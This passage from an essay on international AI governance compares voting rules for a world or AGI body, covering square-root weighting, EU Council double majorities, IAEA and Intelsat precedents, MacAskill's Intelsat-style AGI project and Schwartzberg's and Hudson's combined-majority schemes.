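The best evidence on whether governments would accept square-root votes comes from the EU. In 2000 Sweden proposed that votes in the Council of Ministers, where each national government has one representative, be roughly proportional to the square root of population. The Swedish government presented this as a tidier version of the EU's existing practice of giving large states more votes, but less than in proportion to their population. Few others supported it. Machover thinks the proposal's threshold for passing a decision, 71.57 per cent of the votes, was too high for each state's power to match its share of the votes.

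EU governments negotiated their voting weights in the Treaty of Nice and ended up with weights close to the square root of each country's population, although they had not aimed for this. Barberà and Jackson found that weights close to the square root accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the votes the treaty gave each country, compared with 81 per cent for weights proportional to population.

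In 2004 Życzkowski and Słomczyński, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed weighting each country's votes in the 25-member EU Council by the square root of its population, with a threshold of 62 per cent. The press called this the Jagiellonian Compromise. Poland fought for it almost alone at the EU summit of June 2007. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists discuss policy, defended Penrose's rule as hard to grasp but "correct". EU leaders at the summit chose a double majority of states and population, which the EU still uses.

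The square root probably lost because too few governments stood to gain. Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, compared it for 27 members with the double majority in the EU's failed draft constitution, the same rule that the 2007 summit adopted:

| Share of voting power | Double majority | Square root, threshold 61.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| Poland | 5.9% | 6.5% |
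| Greece | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Malta | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The largest and smallest members did better under the double majority. The middle-sized members would have gained from the square-root rule, but only Poland among them fought seriously for it. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) remarks that politicians have invoked Penrose's suggestion when it suited their interests.

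Some smaller organisations, whose members had much less to lose than Germany did, have used square-root votes. They include the International Mycological Association and the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for a democratic world government.

### Do people in one country vote independently?

The main objection to square-root weighting is that it wrongly assumes people vote independently, as if each tossed a coin. If they did, the average winning margin would be about 800 votes in a country of a million people and about 8,000 in a country of a hundred million, or 50.004 per cent to 49.996. Real national votes are hardly ever that close. People in one country share newspapers, schools, employers and a government, and they often lean the same way.

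In Barberà and Jackson's model, a state's votes should be proportional to the expected surplus of citizens who agree with its delegate over those who disagree. If 62 per cent of a country supports a proposal and 38 per cent opposes it, the surplus is 24 per cent of its population. How much weight larger countries should get therefore depends on how the surplus grows with population.

One model treats each country as a set of blocks of people who think alike, such as farmers or union members, with each block deciding independently. In one version, all blocks are the same size, say a million people, and a larger country has more of them. More blocks mean more disagreement within the country, so the majority's surplus over the minority grows roughly with the square root of population, and votes should too, as Penrose proposed. In the other version, every country has the same number of blocks,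 and larger countries have larger blocks. The surplus is then the same percentage of the population everywhere, so votes should be proportional to population.

The two versions give opposite results for the same three-state assembly. With blocks of a million people, A has nine blocks, B has four and C has one. The expected surpluses are about 2.46 million, 1.5 million and 1 million, so B and C together just outweigh A, and the best rule lets any two states outvote the third. With an equal number of blocks in each state, the best votes are 9, 4 and 1, and A decides alone.

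Barberà and Jackson think the truth lies between the two. Luxembourg surely has more than one block but fewer than Germany, so votes would rise more slowly than population but faster than its square root.

Kurz and colleagues are more critical of the square-root rule, although their model also supports it, for a different reason, if all citizens form their views independently. They consider choices along a scale instead of yes or no, such as how much computing power an AI developer may use before it needs a licence. Each delegate takes the position of the state's median citizen, and the assembly settles on the weighted median of the delegates' positions. When citizens' views are independent, the median of a large state varies less and so lands near the centre more often. A state four times larger than another is then in the deciding position twice as often, even with the same number of votes.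 Doubling its votes, as the square-root rule does, makes that four times as often, which is what equal influence for its citizens requires in this model.

But the result is fragile. If the people of each country also share a small leaning, the medians of large states vary about as much as those of small ones, the advantage of being near the centre disappears, and votes have to be proportional to population. The paper's formula implies that in a country of a million people, a national leaning about a thousandth the size of ordinary differences between individuals moves the median as much as chance does.

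*Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) reviews studies that instead tried to maximise people's welfare or match the result of a worldwide referendum. These also favour weights based on the square root of population when voters are independent, and weights proportional to population when voters within a country think alike. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) also arrives at proportional weights when a collective bias pulls each country's voters in one direction.

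Defenders of the square root reply that a constitution should look at the power that rules give people before anyone knows how they will vote. Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, argues that if a country's votes depended on how united its people had been in the past, citizens could change their future influence by the way they voted, and old results would still count after opinions had changed. Kurth adds that between 1997 and 2007 every one of the 27 EU countries changed its government at least once after a general election, so close results may be more common in Europe than in the large American states that critics had studied. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012) say that nobody has found a good rival model, since the links between voters differ from issue to issue, and they cite work suggesting that those links weaken over time.

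This is a good argument against measuring each country's unity and adjusting its votes, but a weak one for assuming that people vote independently, because someone who knows nothing about how people will vote has no reason to assume that compatriots share nothing. Kurz and colleagues also treat every country alike and use no information about any of them except its size. They allow that compatriots might have something in common, and that is enough to bring back proportional votes.

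For AI, the best weighting may depend on the decision. A proposal to halt a company's project could unite most people in its home country, who would lose jobs and tax revenue, and weights closer to proportional to population suit such a question. Decisions about a very powerful system's values, on matters such as religion or free speech, would divide people within almost every country, so square-root weights look more reasonable. But religious believers in Brazil and Poland might agree with each other, and both Penrose's argument and Barberà and Jackson's assume that opinions in different countries are independent. Barberà and Jackson say that without this independence, the best rule is no longer a set of fixed weights.

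### One delegate for a divided country

A stronger argument for square-root weighting is that a delegate cannot split a country's votes. In their 2012 paper, Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a proposal that most people in Malta support, Italians support by 30 million to 29 million, and all 43 million Spaniards oppose. If votes are proportional to population, Italy's delegate casts 59 million votes for yes. The proposal passes, although about 72 million people oppose it and fewer than 31 million want it.

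Another of their examples has seven states with a total of 100 million people. The largest has 49 million, who favour a proposal by 25 million to 24 million. Each of three states with 16 million people opposes it by three to one, and each of three states with 1 million favours it by two to one. Only 39 per cent of the people want the proposal, but it passes by 52 to 48 under proportional votes. With square-root votes of 7, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, it gets 10 of the 22 votes and fails.

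Square-root votes could still have defeated the majority if the middle-sized states had been split almost evenly and the large state had been nearly unanimous. Barberà and Jackson compare equal and proportional votes in a small case with two countries of one person each and a third of three people, where each person decides by coin toss. Of the 32 possible patterns of opinion, giving each country one vote goes against the majority of people in 2, and proportional votes do so in 6. If the three people in the largest country always agree, however, proportional votes always follow the majority, and equal votes go against it a quarter of the time.

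Requiring each country to cast all its votes the same way also weakens the claim that proportional votes express the will of most people. Governments representing just over half of humanity could pass a decision that only bare majorities of their own citizens support, or just over a quarter of all people. If votes are weighted by the square root of population and the threshold is 55.5 per cent, the same calculation gives about 12 per cent. If a country could send several delegates who voted different ways, as in an elected assembly, most of the case for square-root weighting would disappear.

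We have so far assumed that each delegate follows the wishes of a majority at home, but many governments do not. Barberà and Jackson point out that a large country ruled by a dictator, whose vote is unrelated to what the population wants, should get less weight than a smaller country whose delegate follows its people's wishes. Applied strictly, their formula gives such a dictator no votes. Population weighting, as usually proposed, instead gives an unelected government more votes the more people it rules. If votes were proportional to population, China's government would cast 17 per cent of the world's votes on behalf of people who cannot vote it out. Adjusting for this would require somebody to judge which governments follow their people's wishes, and the governments judged not to would be among those asked to agree to the rule.

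### What small states would lose

Small states have reason to dislike both rules because they would lose voting weight. Even under square-root voting, the gentler rule, Tuvalu would have about a forty-fourth of its current weight in the Assembly. By the UN's population estimates, 69 members would gain weight and 124 would lose it under square-root voting, while 36 would gain and 157 would lose under proportional voting. Changing the Assembly's voting rule would require amending the UN Charter, which takes the approval of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

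Defenders of square-root weighting can fairly point out that it would give the 97 smallest states 17 per cent of the votes, compared with 3.5 per cent under proportional weighting. With the right threshold, even the smallest member would also have power in line with its votes, so none would be left powerless as Luxembourg was. But small states now have the same voting power as the United States, so they are unlikely to find these points reassuring.

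Machover observes that governments mostly want to be able to block decisions. Under a square-root scheme, only raising the threshold would give every member more blocking power, and even then a tiny state could block very little alone. Small states would do better to ask for a second count in which every state has one vote, because the EU's smallest members had more power under a rule of that kind than they would have had under square-root weights.

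## Weighting votes by capability or contribution

If votes in a world assembly were proportional to population, the United States would have 4.2 per cent of them, although American companies lead the development of advanced AI. The assembly could easily outvote the government best placed to carry out its decisions. Some international organisations avoid this by giving more say to members that have the relevant technology or pay most of the costs. A few give every member of a small council one vote but reserve seats for the most capable states, which ensures that those states take part. Others let a member's votes rise with what it pays or uses, which may let a powerful state decide alone.

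### Seats for the most advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Under its statute, the outgoing Board of Governors each year gives seats on the next board to the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a criterion that includes producing uranium. It then adds the most advanced member from each of eight world regions not represented among the ten, which currently brings the total to 13. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects another 22 governors, mostly by regional quotas.

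Each of the 35 governors has one vote. If they all vote, an ordinary decision needs 18 votes and the budget needs 24. The 22 elected members can therefore outvote the 13 most advanced states on ordinary business, but they need the support of at least two of those 13 states to pass a budget. The 13 need at least five elected members to pass anything.

Under the 1944 convention that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the rules for international air travel, every member state has one vote in the Assembly, which elects a Council every three years. The Assembly must give adequate representation to states of chief importance in air transport, to those that provide the most facilities for air navigation, and to regions that would otherwise have no seat. A state's importance gives it a strong claim to a seat but doesn't guarantee one. Russia lost its seat in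 2022 when it won too few votes, months after invading Ukraine. An AI council elected this way could likewise exclude a leading AI state, and the council would then have little chance of inspecting that state's systems while making rules for them.

Countries disagreed from the start about how to decide who was most advanced in atomic energy, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the IAEA Board. In the 1956 negotiations, Egypt said that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, argued that producers were entitled to seats because there would be no agency without them. India warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, the atomic age would have its own "colonial situation". India received a reserved seat on the first Board as the most advanced country in South Asia.

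The statute does not define "most advanced". In 1969 Belgium proposed measuring it by nuclear generating capacity, fuel-cycle activity and wider involvement in nuclear technology, while Pakistan argued that only states with nuclear weapons could claim permanent seats. The General Conference adopted neither proposal. In 1970 it voted 54 to 9 to raise the number of "most advanced" states from five to nine, plus the regional additions. The adopted text grew out of an Italian proposal, and Italy held one of the reserved seats when the change took effect in 1973.

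Without a definition, the Board relies on its own judgement, which can be political. Apartheid South Africa held a reserved seat from 1957 as the most advanced country in its region. In 1977 the Board gave that seat to Egypt, although Egypt had not overtaken South Africa in nuclear technology. Members tolerate such a vague criterion because the Board only has to pick a list of states, and it mostly picks the same ones each time. Weighted voting requires a number for every state, so the same vagueness would lead to disputes over each state's share.

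### Votes that follow money

Weighted votes are less common than equal ones. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, compiled the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45 per cent used majority voting with equal votes, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent used weighted votes. The last figure may be a little high, because rules were easier to find for economic organisations and those founded by major powers, and both kinds weight votes more often than others. The predicted chance of weighted voting was 76 percentage points higher for banks and funds, and 30 points higher for organisations that regulate a commodity such as oil. Blake and Payton's explanation is that these organisations cannot work without particular members. A development bank, for example, needs money from rich countries, which can ask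 for votes in return.

By the same reasoning, an AI body that could achieve nothing without the United States would probably have to offer the country something extra. But Forethought's survey of voting structures points out that commodity agreements had narrow jobs and an obvious way to measure each member's importance, by its exports and imports. An AI body would lack these advantages.

At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes depend mainly on a member's quota, the sum it pays in. The founding articles of 1944 gave each member 250 votes plus one for every 100,000 dollars of quota. The votes that every member gets equally now make up about 5 per cent of the total. A formula guides the quotas, using national income, openness to trade, the variability of trade and capital flows, and currency reserves.

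At the International Monetary Fund, changing quotas or amending the articles of agreement takes 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, which makes it the only country that can veto these changes alone. The threshold was originally 80 per cent, but members raised it to 85 as the American share fell towards 20, which preserved the veto.

The veto also makes the weights hard to correct. According to Forethought, China has too few votes in the IMF and the United States too many, but changing the distribution would require 85 per cent of the vote. An AI body with a similar rule would probably keep reflecting the balance of power at its founding.

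The World Bank's main lending arm uses much the same system. Votes follow shares of the Bank's capital, a simple majority settles most matters, and amendments need 85 per cent. The arm that insures foreign investments adds votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals.

*The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, describes how large economies gain influence relatively cheaply where contributions buy voting power, and can then steer resources towards partners they prefer. The paper found no evidence of such favouritism at more democratic institutions such as the UN. In a shared AI project, the favours could include access to computing power or the best models.

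ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, weights votes by contributions to the reactor. Europe has about 45 per cent, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have about 9 per cent each. If a simple majority decided, Europe would need only one partner to win, while the other six could outvote Europe only if they all voted together. Europe's vote would change the result in 62 of the 64 ways the other six can vote, and each of the six would be decisive in 2 of 64. Europe would therefore have 84 per cent of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, nearly double its share of the votes. But ITER's members accepted unequal votes partly because the biggest decisions must be unanimous, including those on the budget, new members, amendments and the choice of director-general. They also had to adopt the weights themselves unanimously.

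### How Intelsat limited its largest member

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, is a closer precedent for a shared AI project, because one member had most of the technology and most of the votes. Under the 1964 founding text, contained in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each signatory's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. The United States had 61.0 votes, the United Kingdom 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Fifteen others shared the rest.

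The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. On 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, a proposal needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European country. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass anything without the United States.

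If members failed to agree within 60 days, the votes required beyond the American share fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellites for the first global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, and the United Kingdom alone had 8.4. The European members could therefore delay these decisions for two months but could not stop them.

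Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent of the votes in total, and the founders' quotas shrank proportionally as they joined. The United States was therefore guaranteed at least 50.6 per cent, which is 83 per cent of its original 61. The combined quota of Canada, Australia and Japan could fall to about 7.1 per cent, and the United States would then need a fourth partner even after the 60 days.

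Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the American quota was so large. Negotiators estimated future use from international telephone traffic, but they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This added calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico to the American total, so the choice of measure helped determine the balance of power.

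The United States could have built the system alone. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they accepted a weak position in return for a promise to renegotiate.

Intelsat's permanent agreement (1971) based votes on actual use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them. If a governor's share was larger, the other governors divided the excess equally. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could block a decision by the first route, but it needed at least three other governors to join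 it to block one by the second. Member states also met in an assembly where each had one vote.

So the United States, the dominant member, gave up its majority less than ten years after getting it. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading influence it was likely to lose anyway for control of the early decisions. Forethought accepts that a country whose lead in AGI was growing might be less willing to make that trade.

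### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note by the philosopher William MacAskill, borrows heavily from Intelsat. The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Its member countries would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere without its approval. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the chip industry: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Votes follow equity, which MacAskill divides like this:

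| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States makes them alone. The others may have up to 48 per cent of the votes, but their voting power on these decisions is zero. MacAskill intends this because he thinks it makes American participation more likely and lets the project move faster.

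Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what its constitution may contain, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. If all the equity carries votes, the United States has 52 per cent and the other eight founders have 15 per cent between them. Their combined 67 per cent is only a third of a point more than they need, so any founder with more than a third of a point can block a decision unless later investors or countries in good standing make up the shortfall.

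But companies and individuals can buy equity too, and they receive profits without votes. The note does not settle whether their equity counts in the total when members calculate two-thirds. If it does not, the result changes completely:

| Equity that counts | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | 100% |

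In the second row, the United States has 52 of 77 points and can pass major decisions alone. Sales to companies would produce this result only if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points, which may be unlikely. But the equity goes on sale in stages, and unsold equity, like equity sold to companies, has no votes. The United States could therefore start with 67.5 per cent of the votes before any other country had bought a share, when the project might be choosing its main contractor. If the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing also carries no votes, selling 12 points to companies would be enough to give the United States two-thirds.

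As a safeguard against this, the main text also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. With 67.5 per cent of the votes, the United States would still need five other founders. Its Banzhaf share would be about 25 per cent, and each of the other eight would have about 9 per cent. The draft treaty in the same note omits the safeguard, probably by mistake. Under the treaty's wording, the United States could have all the voting power on major decisions too, including the limits on the AI's constitution.

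Forethought's plan would also protect the founding countries by giving all their leaders access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. An ally might have more influence than its votes suggest, but only while its kill switch worked.

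### India's share

A country is in good standing if it has not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. Such countries divide the reserved 10 per cent of equity, half of it equally and half by population. If all 193 UN members took part, India would get 0.026 per cent from the equal half (5/193) and 0.895 per cent from the other half, based on its 17.9 per cent share of the population. Its total would be 0.92 per cent, or about 1.0 per cent if the nine founders took none of the reserved equity.

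India would probably receive money but have no say in decisions unless it joined. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and gives non-members in good standing only a fraction of the profits and other benefits such as access to some models. Board seats go to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, and India would have invested nothing. The main text does suggest that India could vote, because it bases votes on equity and gives voting rights to countries.

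Even if the reserved equity carried votes, each American would have about 240 times as much voting weight as each Indian. India could join and buy more equity, but each percentage point would cost 10 billion dollars if the equity had to pay for the trillion-dollar training run that MacAskill expects by the end of the decade.

China could also join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in making chips, to make China more likely to join. Even if China bought all the equity on sale, it would have too few votes to block a major decision. MacAskill concedes that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict, which weakens the claim that this distribution of votes is the practical one.

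The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people. The United States, which would decide every ordinary question alone, has about 4 per cent. If each state had one vote, countries with so small a share of the population could decide a question only if about half the members, nearly all of them small, voted together. Forethought admits that such a small founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. MacAskill defends the scheme by arguing that the likely alternative is American domination of AI, with no formal role for other countries. By Buchanan and Keohane's comparative standard, this gives the scheme some support, but only until a better one becomes feasible.

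### The case for weights that do not change

In its note on world government, Forethought argues that a country's votes should stay fixed even if its population grows. After AGI, a country might create digital citizens very quickly, or raise children with artificial wombs and robot carers. If every citizen had one vote, the country that grew fastest could seize power without breaking any rule. For example, if two countries had 100 million people each and one created 900 million digital citizens, that country would have 91 per cent of the votes.

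Fixed weights prevent this, but they can become very unfair, as the note says. If the new citizens have real interests, the scheme ignores those of 900 million citizens. A cap like Intelsat's 40 per cent would be less rigid in a body with many members, because votes could be proportional to population until one country came close to dominating.

The danger from digital voters is a good reason to set a date after which new citizens do not bring new votes. But fixing each country's votes at its 2025 population would exclude digital voters just as well as giving the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so the danger does not justify that share. Giving the most votes to the country with the strongest AI industry needs a separate justification, and MacAskill's is feasibility.

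The AGI project also fits poorly with Forethought's claim that the step from one ruler to a hundred million represented people matters most. On ordinary questions, only the American government would have any voting power, so people in the other founding countries would have no say, and a president could tell the American delegate how to vote. Major decisions would fit the claim better if the treaty requires five other founders to agree.

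The same note offers survey evidence for keeping the group small. Across 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military in their own country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. This is some reason to expect a wider electorate to be less protective of democracy, although approving of a strong leader at home is different from approving of one for the world. Even 31 per cent approval is a concern in a project that one member controls.

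MacAskill limits the damage by making the arrangement temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. He does not specify what happens if they fail. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it. Under a similar rule, the United States could keep its 52 per cent by rejecting every alternative. If the old votes instead lapsed at the deadline, the United States would have the most to lose and so would be under pressure to agree.

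### A reason to race

Weighting votes by AI capability gives governments another reason to increase it, which is a serious fault in a body that may have to persuade them to slow down. Suppose votes are proportional to computing power, and two countries have 60 and 40 units. If the first doubles its stock while the second honours a pause, the first country's share rises from 60 to 75 per cent. It can then pass a two-thirds decision that the second could previously have blocked.

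Fixing the voting weights removes the incentive afterwards but strengthens it beforehand, since a government that expects negotiations in three years has good reason to build data centres now. MacAskill lists ways allies could put pressure on the United States, including building a rival AGI programme, threatening to cut corners and race faster, and threatening to sell model weights to China. He thinks these threats might not have to be very credible, because the United States would keep most of the control. Allies would still gain from being able to make the race more dangerous.

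Once the project existed, its ban on outside training would reduce racing among the members, which is a large advantage. A designer could get some of the same benefit by giving votes for things the body wants more of, such as money for safety research or openness to inspectors. This is easier with contribution weighting than with capability weighting. Rich countries could still buy most of the votes, so the scheme would also need a cap.

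### What counts as capability

A scheme could count chips, data centres, researchers or the performance of a country's best models, and each measure would favour different countries. On the Scientific Panel's figures for large computing clusters, American sites alone would give the United States three-quarters of the votes. Counting the machines that make advanced chips would favour the Netherlands, whose claim would resemble the one Belgium made for uranium producers in 1956. The scheme's designers would also have to decide whether an American-owned data centre in the Gulf counts for its host country or the United States.

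States would have reason to mislead one another about their AI capability. If a body gave votes for capability and also limited everyone's computing power, a government would want to exaggerate its capability when the body allotted votes and hide it when inspectors came. Egypt's demand for proof would be harder to satisfy for AI than it was for nuclear power, since a model's abilities are harder to observe than a reactor.

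Any measure could also go out of date quickly. The AGI project would initially require approval for training that used more than 10^27 calculations, but Forethought expects that figure to change as algorithms become more efficient. The note treats a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year as possible during a rapid advance in AI. One chip could then do what had taken 100,000, so a country's stock of chips would be a poor guide to the strength of its AI.

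International organisations rarely adjust this fast. Mayhew reports that an amendment on the IAEA Board's composition, adopted in 1999, had still not entered into force by 2026. Reserved seats at least limit the harm from mistakes. Members only have to agree on a list of perhaps ten leading states, and a country wrongly included gains one vote out of 35. With weighted votes, a mistake of a few percentage points could give one member a majority or a veto.

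### Capability that belongs to companies

When the IAEA began, governments controlled most nuclear programmes, so a state that voted for a rule could usually implement it. By contrast, leading AI development is commercial, and almost all advanced chips are privately owned, as Forethought acknowledges in its study of Intelsat. Capability weighting would give the American government votes for systems it did not build and might not understand, and the government would still have to make the companies follow the rules it voted for.

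Intelsat is a precedent for giving the companies votes instead. The American signatory was Comsat, a private company whose creation Congress authorized in 1962. Telephone carriers and the general public each owned half its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat held the 61 American votes, a majority on the committee, and also managed the satellite system for that committee. In an AI project, a similar arrangement would let a developer vote on whether its own model was safe to release.

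MacAskill would give companies no votes, partly to make the project more legitimate, but companies would still build the AI system. The board would depend on its chosen contractor to explain what the system could do and whether it was safe. Governors from countries without a leading AI company would find it hardest to question those explanations, however many votes they had bought. Votes on deployment would give these governors little control unless the project had its own evaluators, with access to the models and no stake in the contract.

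## Requiring several majorities at once

Every way of weighting votes disappoints somebody with a reasonable claim. Weighting by population leaves small states with almost no votes, weighting by contribution does the same to poor states, and equal votes let states with 3.4 per cent of the world's population outvote the rest. Designers often respond by combining several criteria, either averaging them into a single weight for each state or counting the votes separately on each criterion and requiring a proposal to win every count.

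### Schwartzberg's average

The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, proposed giving each state in the General Assembly a weighted vote of

W = (P + C + M) / 3.

P is the state's percentage of the total population of UN members. C is its percentage of the contributions members have paid to the regular UN budget over the past few years. M is its share of the membership, which is now 1/193, or 0.518 per cent, for every member.

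China has 17.3 per cent of the population, and the United Nations has assigned it 20.0 per cent of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027. If every member pays in full, China's vote is (17.3 + 20.0 + 0.518)/3, or 12.6 per cent of the total. Tuvalu has about 0.0001 per cent of the population and pays the minimum of 0.001 per cent, so its vote is (0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.518)/3, or 0.17 per cent.

The population term should appeal to poor, populous states, the contribution term to rich ones and the membership term to small ones. On 2003 figures, 33 states would have gained voting weight and 158 would have lost it, with the losers' combined share of the votes falling from 83 to 38 per cent. Schwartzberg argued that the smaller share would be worth more to them because the Assembly would have real powers instead of hardly any.

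In 2003 Schwartzberg's formula would have given the United States 9.1 per cent of the votes and China 7.7 per cent, because China paid only 1.5 per cent of the budget. Contributions have changed a great deal since then, and the same formula now gives the United States 8.9 per cent, well behind China. Only money paid counts, so the United States' share would fall to 1.6 per cent if it paid nothing for the whole period. Schwartzberg wanted to give governments a reason to pay their dues, but a designer who adds a contribution term to reassure Washington should check which countries it benefits today.

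Schwartzberg wanted binding decisions to need two-thirds of the votes, weighted by his average, from states with a majority of the population. In World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017), he kept the formula but also required two-thirds of the states, and argued that the Assembly could adopt the scheme by resolution. That argument seems doubtful, since the Assembly can hardly acquire the power to bind states by recommending it.

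### What each extra count does

Suppose a body has five member states. A populous state has 60 per cent of the people and pays 16 per cent of the costs. A rich state has 16 per cent of the people and pays 60 per cent of the costs. Three small states each have 8 per cent of the people and pay 8 per cent of the costs. The five states' yes-or-no votes can combine in 32 ways.

A blocking minority is a group that can stop a decision by refusing to support it, even if it is far too small to pass one. The table lists the smallest such groups under four rules.

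| A proposal needs a majority of | Voting patterns that pass it, out of 32 | Smallest groups that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| States | 16 | Any three states |
| States and people | 11 | The populous state; any three others |
| States, people and contributions | 7 | The populous state; the rich state; all three small states |
| Averaged weights (Schwartzberg's formula) | 16 | The populous and rich states together; either of them with two small states |

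Requiring a majority by population gives the populous state a veto, and requiring a majority by contributions gives the rich state a veto. The small states can still block a proposal if they all oppose it. Of the 32 possible voting patterns, half pass a proposal when only a majority of states is required. That share falls to about a third when a majority by population is also required, and to about a fifth when a majority by contributions is added. If each of the three counts required two-thirds, only 4 of the 32 patterns would pass.

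Averaging keeps decisions as easy to pass as under a simple majority, but it guarantees no state any influence over the outcome. The populous state and the rich state each have 32 per cent of the weighted votes, and the three small states have 12 per cent each. The rich state and two small ones can therefore overrule the populous state with 56 per cent of the votes, although they have only 32 per cent of the people. The populous and rich states can also together outvote all three small ones.

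In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting to ease the tradeoff between efficient decisions and protection for members. A member would buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. A state could then prevail on the few questions it cares about most without a standing veto. Rich states could outspend the rest unless every member received the same budget of voting credits. Posner and Sykes also concede that the idea may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt.

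### Hudson's binding triad

*Binding Triad, Anyone?* (Silva, 1990) describes a proposal by Richard Hudson, an American journalist who had covered the UN for twenty years, to let the General Assembly make binding decisions. A resolution would need three two-thirds majorities: one of states, one with votes weighted by population, and one with votes weighted by contributions to the UN. The Assembly could not decide a country's internal affairs or have its own armed forces, and the World Court would settle doubts about the Assembly's powers. A government would probably argue that an AI training run on its own territory was an internal affair, so the Court might have to rule on that before the Assembly could vote to halt the run.

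If all 193 members voted today, India and China together could block a resolution on the population count, with 35 per cent of the people, and the United States and China together could block one on the contribution count, with 42 per cent of the budget. No state could block a resolution alone. The United States could have in the UN's first years, when it paid about 40 per cent of the budget, but at its present 22 per cent it could be bound by orders it had voted against. It would therefore be hard to persuade Washington to accept the triad if the orders might concern American AI companies.

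The 65 least populous states, with 0.9 per cent of the world's people, could also block any decision. Schwartzberg considered this the triad's main fault and preferred his average for that reason. But small states would have to help amend the Charter before the Assembly could issue orders, and they would have little reason to do so if they could then be outvoted on everything.

### Double majorities in use

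Under the European Union's double majority rule, most proposals in the Council of Ministers need the support of 55 per cent of member states (15 of the 27) that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Germany, France and Italy have about 47 per cent of the population, which would be enough to block any proposal on the percentages alone. The treaty prevents this by requiring at least four states for a blocking minority on the population count, so the three need at least one other state to join them. The count of states protects small states as a group, because any 13 members can block a proposal and the 13 smallest have only about a tenth of the population.

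Forethought notes that the EU Council still needs unanimity, rather than a double majority, on tax and security. If a world body borrowed the double majority, governments might also require unanimity on security, and they would almost certainly treat an order to halt frontier AI as a security matter.

The Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects in poorer countries. Its Council tries to reach consensus, but if it holds a formal vote, a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of countries that have given 60 per cent of total contributions. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore decide alone how to spend the money. Past payments count towards the contribution total, so a country that stops paying keeps some of its influence, unlike under Schwartzberg's formula. This arrangement would suit a fund that bought computing power for poor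 countries, but it suits a decision about dangerous AI less well, because people who neither give nor receive money could still be harmed.

### The chambers of the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its Council of 36 states contains four chambers. One has four major consumers or importers of the minerals concerned, another has four of the largest investors in seabed mining, and a third has four major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. The fourth consists of the developing countries among the other 24 members. A substantive decision normally needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three states in the same four-member chamber can therefore block a decision that the other 33 support. Some decisions, such as how to share the revenue, need consensus.

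Separate chambers protect interests that a count of states or people would miss. An AI council could have one chamber for states with frontier developers, another for states that make chips and a third for states that depend on foreign systems. The members would then have to decide which states belonged in each chamber. Their decision could determine whether the chipmaking chamber included the Netherlands, which supplies essential lithography machines, and Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips but which most governments don't recognize as a state.

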